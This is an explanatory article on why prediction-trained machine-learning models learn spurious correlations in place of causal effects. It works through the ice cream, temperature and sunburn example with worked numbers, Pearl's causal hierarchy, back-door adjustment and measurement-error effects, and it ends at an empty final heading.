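# Why machine-learning models confuse spurious correlations with causal effects: the temperature, ice cream and sunburn example

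## The example and the ideas it rests on

Machine-learning models are programs that get their behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. Most work by finding which things tend to occur together in the data. That is enough for many purposes, but two things can occur together without either affecting the other. Statisticians call this a spurious correlation, and anyone who mistakes it for cause and effect will make bad decisions based on it.

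A common classroom illustration uses temperature, ice cream and sunburn. On hot, sunny days, people eat more ice cream and more of them get sunburned. Suppose someone records ice cream consumption and sunburn over a year but leaves out the weather. The two rise and fall together, so a model trained on this data will find a strong link, which will probably appear again the next year. But ice cream doesn't cause sunburn, so a town that banned it would have just as many cases.

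The example is useful because readers already know the right answer, so they can easily see where a method goes wrong. The same mistake is much harder to spot with less familiar quantities.

### The basic terms

Two quantities are correlated when they vary together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of Montréal, where fewer people drink their morning coffee on café terraces as the temperature drops. The relationship need not be a straight line, since warmer weather brings no more customers once every table is full. "Correlation" can also mean the coefficient that measures straight-line relationships, but the broader sense is the one that matters for machine learning.

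A causal effect is the change in one quantity that results from setting another to a new value. Warmer weather makes people eat more ice cream, but as far as anyone knows, eating ice cream has no effect on sunburn.

A confounder is a common cause of two quantities that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Scribbr's *Confounding Variables*, a 2023 student guide by Lauren Thomas, requires only that a confounder correlate with the supposed cause and have a causal relation to the supposed effect. The course notes in Stanford's *Causal Inference I* require it to cause both. The stricter definition is better because the looser one would count time spent outdoors as a confounder of temperature's effect on sunburn. Time outdoors correlates with temperature and causes sunburn, but it is one of the steps by which temperature affects sunburn.

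A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, and the arrows never form a loop. In this example, one arrow runs from temperature to ice cream and another from temperature to sunburn. The most important feature of the graph is that no arrow connects ice cream and sunburn. The absence of that arrow is based on knowledge about skin and dairy products, because it could not be inferred from the two columns of data.

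"Temperature" is shorthand in this graph, because sunburn is caused by ultraviolet light rather than heat. Fiveable's study-guide entry *confounding variable* makes sunlight the confounder for that reason, while a teaching video on the subtitling site Amara keeps temperature but describes it as a proxy for the amount of sun. A more careful graph would separate heat, sunshine and time outdoors, which the three-variable version combines.

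An intervention changes a system by setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), contrasts this with conditioning, which means looking only at the cases where a variable has a certain value, without changing the system. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable it sets. If a researcher hands out ice cream by coin toss, temperature no longer affects who eats it, so the graph loses the arrow from temperature to ice cream. Hot days and cool days then have the same share of ice cream eaters, so eaters and non-eaters burn at the same rate, and the correlation disappears.

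The notation follows the same distinction:

- P(sunburn | ice cream) is the probability of sunburn among people who turn out to have eaten ice cream.
- P(sunburn | do(ice cream)) is the probability of sunburn if someone made everybody eat it.

In the ice cream example, the rate of sunburn observed when people eat ice cream is higher than the overall rate, while the rate when an intervention sets ice cream consumption equals the overall rate. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell acknowledge that the do-notation assumes the intervention has no side effects. Closing every ice cream kiosk on the seafront might keep some families at home, which would reduce sunburn for a reason unrelated to eating ice cream.

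### Where correlations come from

A correlation between ice cream and sunburn could arise in at least five ways. Hartford's lecture slides, *Causality*, list three ways two things can be correlated: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both have a common cause. Selection and chance are two more.

- Ice cream could affect sunburn. Perhaps people stand in the sun to queue for it. If so, a ban would help a little.
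- Sunburn could affect ice cream, if people with sore shoulders go and buy something cold. The two columns might look exactly the same, but a ban would do nothing for anyone's skin. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning shows the asymmetry with online shopping: recommending laptops also sells laptop bags, whereas promoting bags does not sell laptops.
- A common cause could drive both, as the weather does here. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, has a good example from driving. In data from a car's dashboard, the turn indicator and the angle of the steering wheel correlate strongly, and someone who knew nothing of driving might conclude that the indicator turns the wheel. The driver's intention to turn, which appears nowhere in the data, produces both.
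- Selection could create the link. Cho's case is a house alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. The two are unrelated in general, but once the alarm has gone off, feeling an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The alarm is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and picking cases by a collider ties its causes together. Imagine a kiosk that sells only ice cream and after-sun lotion, and a dataset that covers only its customers. Anyone who didn't buy ice cream came for the lotion, and so has probably burnt. Among customers, ice cream would seem to protect the skin.
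- Chance could do it. UC San Diego's *Spurious correlations*, a lecture slide, gives the distinguishing mark: a chance correlation would go away in a larger sample.

Chance is the only explanation on the list that more data of the same kind can rule out. A hundred more summers of ice cream and sunburn records would give a very precise estimate of the correlation's size but would not show what produces it.

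### What a prediction-trained model does

A prediction-trained model is one that its developer fits only to make its average error on a fixed dataset small. The developer supplies N past cases, each pairing an input x with an outcome y. Here x is ice cream and y is sunburn; a case might be one person on one day, or one day in one town. A loss function L scores how wrong the model's guess is on a single case. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, to solve

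min over θ of (1/N) × [L(x₁, y₁; θ) + L(x₂, y₂; θ) + … + L(x_N, y_N; θ)]

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The expression does not depend on why x and y are correlated, so swapping the columns and running the same procedure will produce a model that predicts ice cream from sunburn.

Cho shows how this happens in a simple network. At each training step, a weight (one of the numbers in θ) increases when the input and the value the network should have computed from it have the same sign. Over many steps, the weight comes to encode how strongly the two correlate. Cho concludes that the methods in the notes, with the possible exception of reinforcement learning, rely almost entirely on association.

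Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training produces. Human hints are one way to narrow the choice.

### Forecasting and deciding

Strictly speaking, a model that predicts sunburn from ice cream is not wrong, but it can mislead people, depending on what they use it for.

A pharmacist in a seaside town might have to decide how much after-sun lotion to order using an ice cream kiosk's sales figures but no weather records. The pharmacist needs to predict who will be sunburnt, and ice cream sales are a good guide even though they don't cause sunburn. Cho calls reliance on correlation "perfectly fine" when the aim is to fill in missing values like this.

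*Cause or Coincidence*, a case study from a causal inference course, describes a mayor who learns that cities with more ice-cream trucks have more crime and wonders whether to ban the trucks. Similarly, in the sunburn example, the mayor enters zero for ice cream in the pharmacist's model and gets a low forecast for sunburn, because the days without ice cream in the records were cold. The forecast is right for days when people happen not to want ice cream but wrong for days when the mayor forbids it. In Hartford's terms, the model has estimated E[y | t], the average outcome y among cases where t was observed. The mayor needs E[y | do(t)], the average outcome if someone sets t, which comes from a different distribution.

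A correlation is enough when the user only wants to predict and whatever produced the correlation stays the same. Bell and Wang give an example that meets both conditions about as well as any. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so night-time brightness predicts the tides fairly well, even though shining a lamp on the sea would not change them.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the kiosk halves its prices in a cool week. Ice cream sales jump, the model predicts a rise in sunburn, and the pharmacist orders lotion that nobody needs. The pharmacist did not intervene, but the kiosk's price cut caused a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Forecasters may therefore need to consider causes more than they expect, because other people's interventions can break the correlations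 they rely on.

### What "spurious" means

*Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (2021) traces the word "spurious" from the statistician Karl Pearson, who already tied it to causation, through the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who gave it a precise causal meaning. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and "shortcuts", and sorted the 287 relevant ones by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. Many papers gave more than one reason.

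| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Does it apply to predicting sunburn from ice cream? |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on new data | 126 (44%) | Only if something other than the weather starts to move ice cream sales |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Depends on what the developer takes the task to be |
| It does harm | 80 (28%) | Not when ordering lotion; perhaps if a ban takes the place of sunscreen |
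| A human would not use it | 53 (18%) | Hardly: a person with no weather report might well use it |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) | Yes |

The pharmacist's model could avoid the four popular objections and still rely on a correlation that is spurious in the original sense. The objections are also distinct from one another in less artificial cases. Bell and Wang discuss a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token, which technicians place at the corner of the image in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Researchers might raise four complaints, each suggesting a different repair: that the token is irrelevant to lungs, that the model will fail at a new hospital, that no doctor would diagnose that way, and that patients could come to harm.

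Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on who is judging it, which seems a fair description of the literature. They make a strong criticism of the most popular sense of the term, in which a correlation is spurious if it doesn't generalise. Researchers who use this sense rarely specify which new conditions the correlation should hold under, and if it had to hold under all conceivable conditions, every correlation would be spurious.

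In the causal sense, a spurious correlation is a real association in the data that does not reflect an effect of one quantity on the other. This definition is better because whether ice cream affects sunburn does not depend on what a developer hoped for. It is hard to apply, though, since nobody knows the causal graph for most datasets. It also excludes misleading correlations in which the effect runs the other way. If sunburn led people to buy ice cream, the correlation would not be spurious, but a mayor who concluded that ice cream causes sunburn would be just as mistaken.

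### The family of ice cream examples

Teachers have paired ice cream with many different harms. The blog post *Statistics* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) uses drowning, since people also swim more on sunny days. The Turing Way's *Confounding Variables* uses shark attacks. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use violent crime and call the example famous. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* quotes the forecaster Nate Silver on forest fires. In each version, the causal graph has one arrow from hot weather to ice cream and another from hot weather to the harm. The burglary in Cho's alarm example is a different kind of case, because it illustrates selection. The sunburn version has no known author. Scribbr and Fiveable present it without credit, and the video on Amara calls it "a pretty classic example" without naming a source.

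People have made this mistake in practice. The University of Minnesota's *Soft drinks and polio* (2010) describes two letters that a St. Paul chiropractor wrote to the university's polio research committee at the end of 1946. Polio increased in warm weather, when people drank more soft drinks, and the chiropractor concluded, "I am sure it is the soft drinks that is causing polio."

A better-known polio story is less reliable. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, a doctor named Benjamin Sandler noticed in 1949 that polio and ice cream consumption rose together, and inferred that sugar made children susceptible. The Asheville newspaper Mountain Xpress, drawing on local press reports of the time, reports instead that Sandler went public in August 1948, during an outbreak in the city, and that his theory came from experiments in 1938 in which he had lowered rabbits' blood sugar and then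 infected them with polio. The head of the county medical society called the theory "ridiculous". The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis replied that most of the rabbits had not caught the disease and that the University of Michigan had tried to repeat the result in 1941 and failed. On this account, Sandler relied on an experiment that failed to replicate, rather than simply mistaking a summer correlation for a cause. He had intervened, which is what the ice cream example is supposed to teach people to do.

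## Working out what a prediction-trained model learns

With a few numbers attached, anyone can work through the ice cream example by hand. Suppose a resident of the seaside town keeps a diary for 1,000 days, half of them hot. The resident eats ice cream on 80% of the hot days and 20% of the cold ones. Sunburn follows on 20% of the hot days and 2% of the cold ones, whatever the resident eats. Leaving chance aside, the diary comes out like this:

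| Weather | Ice cream | Days | Days with sunburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Yes | 400 | 80 |
| Hot | No | 100 | 20 |
| Cold | Yes | 100 | 2 |
| Cold | No | 400 | 8 |

Ice cream makes no difference in this table. On hot days the resident burns 20% of the time both with ice cream (80 of 400 days) and without it (20 of 100), and on cold days the rate is 2% either way.

If the weather column is removed, the model has only the ice cream column to predict from. Sunburn occurred on 82 of the 500 ice cream days (16.4%) and 28 of the other 500 (5.6%). The model will predict those two rates, and the risk will look almost three times as high on ice cream days.

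The gap comes entirely from the mix of days. Four in five ice cream days were hot, against one in five of the rest:

- P(sunburn | ice cream) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%
- P(sunburn | no ice cream) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

If the mayor made everybody eat ice cream every day, half the days would still be hot:

- P(sunburn | do(ice cream)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

A ban gives the same sum, 11%. All three lines use the same two sunburn rates, and only the weights change. The weights stay at one half under an intervention because ice cream no longer depends on the weather.

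### Why training keeps the association

Suppose the developer chooses squared error as the loss and codes sunburn as 1 and no sunburn as 0. If the model guesses q on every ice cream day, its average loss on those days is

0.164 × (1 − q)² + 0.836 × q²

which is lowest at q = 0.164. The log loss, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, has its minimum in the same place.

A model that guesses 11% every day, which is the correct answer to the mayor's question, has an average squared error of 0.0979 over the whole diary. The model that guesses 16.4% and 5.6% has an error of 0.0950. The difference is small, but squared error is the only standard the developer has given the training procedure, so training moves the model's guesses away from the mayor's answer and towards the pharmacist's.

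The same thing happens when the quantities are continuous. Put temperature, ice cream and sunburn on a standard scale, where each has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

- ice cream = 0.8 × temperature + noise
- sunburn = 0.6 × temperature + separate noise

This second version of the example uses new data, with stronger links than in the diary. The true effect of ice cream on sunburn is still zero, because ice cream doesn't appear in the line for sunburn.

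A developer without temperature records fits sunburn = b × ice cream. When both variables are standardised, the best b is the average of ice cream × sunburn. Multiplying their two equations together gives 0.8 × 0.6 × (temperature squared), plus terms involving noise that average to zero. Temperature squared averages 1, so b = 0.48. One standard deviation more ice cream therefore goes with about half a standard deviation more sunburn.

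Training moves the slope b toward 0.48, the value that minimizes the average squared error, 1 − 0.96b + b². Suppose b starts at 0, the causally correct value. Gradient descent repeatedly changes b by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.2 × (0.48 − b), so the slope goes from 0 to 0.096, then 0.173, then 0.234, and reaches 0.474 after twenty steps.

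This calculation depends on the temperature coefficients only through their product. If temperature had no influence and ice cream itself raised sunburn by 0.48, every training step would be the same as it is now.

Testing the model on held-out days doesn't reveal the problem. The fitted model's error is 1 − 0.48² = 0.77 on the training days and will be about the same on the test days, because the weather drives both columns there too. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* points out that when developers shuffle a dataset before splitting it, as they usually do, the test half comes from the same circumstances as the training half, so the result won't surprise them.

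### What more data does

The standard error of a slope measures how much the slope would vary across batches of days collected in the same way. Here it is roughly √(0.77/n), or 0.88/√n, where n is the number of days, if the days are independent.

| Days | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.463 to 0.497 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.478 to 0.482 |

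The slope is more than five standard errors from the true causal effect, zero, at 100 days, and about 547 standard errors from it at a million days. Anyone who reads the slope as a causal effect becomes more certain of a wrong answer as the data grow, and the confidence interval never moves closer to zero.

In the diary version, the small sample gives some accidental protection against a false conclusion. With 100 days, the gap between 16.4% and 5.6% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so a cautious analyst would not draw a conclusion from it. A million days would shrink the margin to about 0.12 points and remove that reason for caution.

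A similar problem occurs in surveys. Meng calls it the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and illustrates it with survey estimates of the Trump vote. On average, the larger a state's voter population, the further the actual vote share lay outside the usual 95% interval. The survey error came from who ended up in the sample, which isn't the problem with the diary, since it covers every day. But in both cases, more data shrinks the interval and leaves the bias unchanged. According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, the fault lies with error bars that count only sampling error when they should count total error. That is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for ice cream because the analyst would need to know how large the confounding is, and the two columns don't contain that information.

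### Handing out ice cream at random

An experiment can show that ice cream doesn't cause sunburn. Suppose the town hands out ice cream by lottery, with the same average amount and spread as before. Temperature no longer influences how much each person eats, so the average product of ice cream and sunburn is zero. The old model still predicts 0.48 × ice cream, so its mean squared error becomes 1 + 0.48² = 1.23.

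| Prediction | Error on ordinary days | Error on lottery days |
|---|---|---|
| The average, every day | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.48 × ice cream | 0.77 | 1.23 |

On lottery days the town would do better to throw the model away and guess the average. The penalty, 0.23, is exactly the size of the earlier gain. (A model with temperature as an input as well would have an error of 0.64 in both columns.)

The training procedure itself is sound. If the developer collects new data during the lottery and fits the same equation with the same loss, the slope comes out at zero, which is the correct causal effect. As Hartford notes, when the experimenter randomises the treatment, the data come from the interventional distribution, so ordinary supervised learning estimates the causal effect.

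Acting on the ice cream model fitted to ordinary days only wastes effort. In other cases, acting on such a model does harm, because an observed association can point in the opposite direction from the effect. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs a medical example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and nearly all of these have high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills every other patient who takes it. In the records, 74% of patients on the drug survive, compared with 32% of those off it, so the drug looks effective. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody.

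### Two worlds with the same records

No method can extract the right answer from the diary's two columns without an experiment, because a world with a different right answer could produce the same columns.

In the weather world, as in the diary, hot days lead to both ice cream and sunburn. In the additive world, weather affects neither. The resident tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to eat ice cream, and the local ice cream contains an additive that makes skin sensitive to light. The resident gets sunburned on 16.4% of days with ice cream and 5.6% of days without it.

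| | Weather world | Additive world |
|---|---|---|
| Days with ice cream and sunburn | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Days with ice cream, no sunburn | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| Days with sunburn, no ice cream | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Days with neither | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Sunburn rate if everybody eats ice cream | 11% | 16.4% |
| Sunburn rate if nobody does | 11% | 5.6% |

The top four rows contain everything we could learn from two columns of records, even with infinitely many days of data. A ban would roughly halve sunburn in the additive world and do nothing in the weather world, but any method that uses only those rows must give the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

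The records narrow the range of possible answers somewhat. If everybody had to eat ice cream, the days when the resident would have eaten it anyway would turn out as before, and those with sunburn make up 8.2% of all days. Sunburn could occur on none, some or all of the other half of the days. So the sunburn rate under compulsory ice cream lies between 8.2% and 58.2%, and by the same reasoning the rate under a ban lies between 2.8% and 52.8%. The mayor can't tell from such wide ranges whether a ban would help or hurt, and more days of the same diary would not narrow them.

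Adding the missing weather column does not remove the whole difficulty, because a third world matches the diary on all three columns. In it, the resident again decides by coin toss whether to eat ice cream, eating it heats up the town, and heat causes sunburn. If 80% of days turn hot after ice cream and 20% without it, the four rows of the original diary still contain 400, 100, 100 and 400 days, with the same numbers of sunburns. But making ice cream compulsory in this world would produce a sunburn rate of 16.4%.

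We can reject this third world because we know that ice cream doesn't change the weather, but that knowledge comes from outside the diary. If the three columns recorded proteins in a cell instead, a researcher might not know which protein affects which. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of models of this kind. In the first, X affects Z and Z affects Y, while in the second, Y affects Z and Z affects X. Both models imply the same distribution and the same pattern of independence among the three variables, but X has an effect on Y only in the first.

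A causal effect can also be hidden in data that show no correlation. In another of their examples, two fair coins describe each patient. Patients take a treatment if their coins match, and recover if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose coins show tails then heads, but they never take it because their coins don't match. In the records, treatment and recovery are independent, since half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. If a doctor treated everybody, three quarters would recover.

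Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, build this separation into their mathematical framework, in which a modeller specifies the observed distribution and, separately, the distribution that would follow each intervention. They use the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which can depend strongly on each other in the observed distribution even though setting one leaves the other unchanged. A causal graph with only those two variables can't represent this, because variables with no arrow between them must be independent. The modeller has to add temperature, and then perhaps the state of the economy, and must assume when they stop adding variables that no other common cause remains.

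### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. Each level has its own notation. The note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains what is needed to answer questions at the upper two levels.

| Level | A question about sunburn | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How often do people who eat ice cream burn? | Records |
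| Intervention (doing) | How often would people burn if everybody ate ice cream? | A randomised trial, or records combined with a causal graph |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | This person ate ice cream and burned. Would they have burned without it? | A model of the mechanisms that produce sunburn |

The lottery settles the question about intervention but not the counterfactual one. Suppose 11% of people burn when they eat ice cream and 11% burn when they don't. Ice cream might affect nobody, or it might cause sunburn in 11% of people and prevent it in a different 11%. The averages are the same in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish them, although the difference matters to someone who ate ice cream and burned.

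In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, each level leads to a different policy. Patients choose between an AI physician and a human one. A year later, 90% of those who chose the AI are alive, compared with 80% of those who chose the human, so the AI looks better in the records. The human would look better in a randomised trial, because 94% of patients would survive if everyone saw the human and 89% if everyone saw the AI. But the patients who chose the AI would have had a 98% survival rate with the human, and those who chose the human would have had 85% with the AI. The best policy is to give all patients the physician they didn't choose, for a survival rate of 95%. The numbers are invented, and the last gain is only a percentage point, but the example shows that even a perfect trial can miss the best policy.

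### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the two-worlds argument describes the normal situation and does not depend on a carefully chosen example.

Their theorem concerns structural causal models. Such a model has background variables, which come from outside the system and have some probability distribution, and observed variables, each of which a function computes from background variables and other observed variables. The weather world is one: background chance decides whether the day is hot, and further chance, together with the heat, decides about ice cream and sunburn. The theorem has these conditions:

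- The model has finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values.
- The functions contain no loops, so that causes come before their effects.
- The background variables may depend on one another in any way, which allows for hidden common causes.

For a given true model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model with the same observed variables that agrees with it on all lower-level questions also agrees on all higher-level ones. If the intervention level collapsed to the association level, complete records would determine the result of every possible experiment. By the theorem, the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero, when models that agree on all three levels are counted as one. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume, and a set of measure zero is like a line on a page, which has no area. Someone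 who picked a model at random from any smooth distribution would have probability zero of picking one in which a collapse occurs.

The result for the step from association to intervention is even stronger and has no exceptions. For any true model, another model matches all of its observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. The proof is similar to the construction above. If the true model contains any dependence between variables, a rival model can reproduce the whole distribution from a single hidden cause, with no observed variable affecting any other. If it contains no dependence, a rival can include an effect that never appears in the records, like the treatment that would cure only people who never take it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion using different mathematics.

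In some models, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question. This is true, for example, if Y always copies X, with no chance involved. The phrase "measure zero" refers to these rare exceptions.

The theorem concerns answering every question at a level, so an analyst may still be able to work out particular effects from records plus a few assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general impossibility result, and much of their paper is about how a causal graph makes such inferences possible. The theorem does rule out making them with no assumptions at all. More data would not remove that limit, because the theorem already assumes the analyst knows the observed distribution perfectly.

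### Larger networks and more variables

The theorem also applies to larger models. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies structural causal models in which every function is a neural network. It proves that these can match any model covered by the hierarchy theorem on all three levels, and that the theorem still holds for them. A sufficiently large network could therefore represent either the weather world or the additive world perfectly. Both fit the two columns equally well, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. To get causal answers, Xia and colleagues constrain the network with a causal graph, and their algorithm checks whether the graph and the data together determine the effect.

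In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures the missing information in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that could supply the missing answers. In the simplest construction, a fair coin toss sets one variable, and every other variable copies its parent in a tree. All the variables always agree, whatever the shape of the tree, so the records don't show which variable copies which. There are 9 such trees for three variables and a billion for ten.

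A denser construction has 21 variables and 100 possible arrows. Each arrow may be present or absent, so there are about 10³⁰ possible worlds, all with identical records. If the true world is drawn at random from these, a learner that only observes has at most one chance in 10³⁰ of getting all the intervention answers right, however much data it collects. Ten well-chosen experiments would be enough to identify the true world, if each one reveals the full distribution that follows the intervention.

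Emadi designed these cases to be as hard as possible. In real data, variables rarely copy each other perfectly, and the imperfections sometimes rule out a few of the candidate graphs. Emadi's result for someone who already knows the graph is more useful in practice. If the background influences on the variables are independent of one another, and every combination of values sometimes occurs, then the graph and the observed distribution together determine the results of all interventions, and the missing information shrinks to a constant that doesn't grow with the number of variables. This guarantee fails if some variables share a hidden cause, and Emadi constructs systems of that kind in which the missing information grows in proportion to the number of variables, even for someone who knows the correct graph.

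## Choosing what to hold fixed

An analyst who knows the causal graph can often answer the mayor's question from records, without a lottery. The usual method is adjustment, which means comparing cases that share the same value of a confounder and then averaging over its values. For the diary, the formula is

P(sunburn | do(ice cream)) = P(sunburn | ice cream, hot) × P(hot) + P(sunburn | ice cream, cold) × P(cold)

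Every term on the right-hand side comes from the diary. The sum is 11% with or without ice cream, as before, so the estimated effect of ice cream on sunburn is zero.

*The Effects of Interventions* derives this formula from two things that an intervention does not change. Making everyone eat ice cream would not change how many days are hot or how often someone burns given the weather and what they ate.

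Adjustment also corrects the slope in the continuous version. For standardised variables, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, write the ice cream coefficient in a model that also includes temperature as

(r_IS − r_IT × r_TS) / (1 − r_IT²)

where r is a correlation and I, T and S stand for ice cream, temperature and sunburn. The numbers give (0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.64) = 0. Adding a temperature column therefore takes the coefficient from 0.48 to 0, with no change to the training procedure.

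Adjustment can reverse the apparent direction of a real effect. *The Effects of Interventions* uses invented records of 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. About 78% of those who took it recovered, against 83% of those who didn't. But most of the drug takers were women, who recovered less often than men whether or not they took it. Adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83% if everybody takes the drug and 78% if nobody does.

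The method compares days with and without ice cream at the same temperature, so the diary must contain both. If the resident ate ice cream on every hot day and never on a cold one, the diary would contain no hot days without ice cream, and the formula would be missing a value.

### The back-door rule

Temperature is the right variable to hold fixed because of its position in the graph. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path begins with an arrow into the supposed cause, so it can carry an association but not an effect of that cause. The diary's graph has one: ice cream ← temperature → sunburn. *A Survey of Learning Causality with Data* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes another in an ice cream shop, where hot weather raises both sales and the electricity bill. Increasing the bill by leaving the lights on all night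 would not increase sales.

The back-door rule tells an analyst to hold fixed a set of variables that meets two conditions:

- The set blocks every back-door path.
- The set contains nothing that the supposed cause affects.

Holding a variable fixed blocks any path on which it is a common cause or an intermediate step. If the variable is instead a common effect on the path, called a collider, the path carries no association until someone holds fixed the collider or one of its effects.

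Free software such as dagitty can take a causal graph and find the sets of variables that satisfy the rule. The analyst still has to supply the graph and measure the variables well, and both are easy to get wrong.

### A noisy thermometer

Suppose the temperature readings contain random error. Their reliability, r, is the share of their variance that comes from the true temperature. Error weakens the readings' correlations with ice cream and sunburn to 0.8√r and 0.6√r, and putting these into the formula above gives

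remaining coefficient = 0.48 × (1 − r) / (1 − 0.64r)

| Reliability of the readings | Ice cream coefficient after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.48 |

Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8 for a questionnaire scale, according to *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016). In this example, controlling for a temperature measurement with that reliability would leave two fifths of the spurious slope in place.

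Crude categories do the same damage. If temperature follows a bell curve and the analyst records only whether each day was above or below average, the effective reliability is 2/π, or 0.64, and a coefficient of 0.29 remains. (The diary escapes this problem only because its sunburn rates depend on nothing finer than hot or cold.)

More data makes the leftover association look more convincing. With a reliability of 0.8 and 100 days of data, the remaining 0.20 is about 1.7 standard errors from zero, so a cautious analyst might attribute it to chance. With 10,000 days, it is more than 16 standard errors from zero.

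Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which temperature drove both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the analysis that controlled for ratings found a spurious link 92% of the time. They also calculated that with much weaker correlations of 0.2, 30,000 observations, and a reliability of 0.8 for both the predictor and the control, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one 25% of the time.

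An analyst can detect the problem by improving the measurement. Averaging two thermometers with independent errors raises the reliability from 0.8 to 0.89, and the coefficient falls from 0.20 to 0.12. If it keeps falling as the thermometers get better, the remaining coefficient is probably due to confounding too. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error explicitly. These can recover the correct coefficient of zero, but only if the assumed reliability is right. An analyst who assumed a reliability of 0.9 when it was actually 0.8 would still get 0.12.

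### Heat and sunlight

Even a perfect thermometer measures only a proxy for ultraviolet light, and the two don't always rise and fall together. The 2018 commentary *Time and Place as Modifiers of Personal UV Exposure* plots both for a sunny January day in Melbourne. Ultraviolet light weakened steadily through the afternoon, while the temperature kept rising until mid-afternoon. At six in the evening the air was still in the mid-30s Celsius, but there was little risk of sunburn.

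Surprisingly, adjusting for temperature can still work. Suppose sunshine warms the air, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two, and

- ice cream = 0.8 × temperature + noise
- sunburn = 0.75 × sunshine + noise

Ice cream, temperature and sunburn then have the same correlations as before, and the adjusted coefficient is again zero. The back-door path is now ice cream ← temperature ← sunshine → sunburn, and holding temperature fixed blocks it. Cinelli and colleagues count a variable in temperature's position as a good control, even though it isn't a common cause of ice cream and sunburn.

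This depends on ice cream responding to the weather only through heat. If a bright sky also makes people want ice cream, a second back-door path runs from ice cream through sunshine to sunburn, bypassing temperature. Suppose

- ice cream = 0.3 × temperature + 0.4 × sunshine + noise

with the other relationships unchanged. The unadjusted slope is still 0.48, but adjusting for temperature now leaves 0.18. Real sales probably do depend on more than heat. Fortune (2024) reports that Unilever, the maker of Magnum, partly blamed a hot but rainy British summer for a 10% fall in its ice cream sales volume.

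Adjusting for a record of sunshine would remove the 0.18, but a better thermometer would not reduce it. *The Effects of Interventions* points out that any two sets of variables that both satisfy the back-door rule must give the same answer, which provides a useful check. Here, adjusting for temperature gives 0.18 and adjusting for sunshine gives 0, so at least one of the two is not enough. The analyst has to use knowledge of weather and skin to decide which.

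The shape of temperature's relationship with sunburn and ice cream sales also matters. The commentary cites an Australian study in which sunburn was about twice as likely at 19–27 °C as at lower or higher temperatures, presumably because people stay outside when it is warm but look for shade when it is very hot. Ice cream sales may follow a similar curve. Unilever's finance chief told investors that there is a "sweet spot for temperature", above which people buy cold drinks instead.

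If ice cream eating and sunburn both peak at middle temperatures, a model that includes temperature as a straight line may remove none of the association between them. For example, over equal numbers of cool, warm and very hot days, the resident might eat ice cream on 20%, 80% and 20% of them, and burn on 2%, 20% and 2%. Sunburn then occurs on 14% of ice cream days and 4% of the others. Neither quantity has a straight-line relationship with temperature, so adding temperature to a linear model does not change the 10-point gap. Comparing days within each temperature band, as the adjustment formula requires, removes it.

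### Posts about ice cream and sunburn

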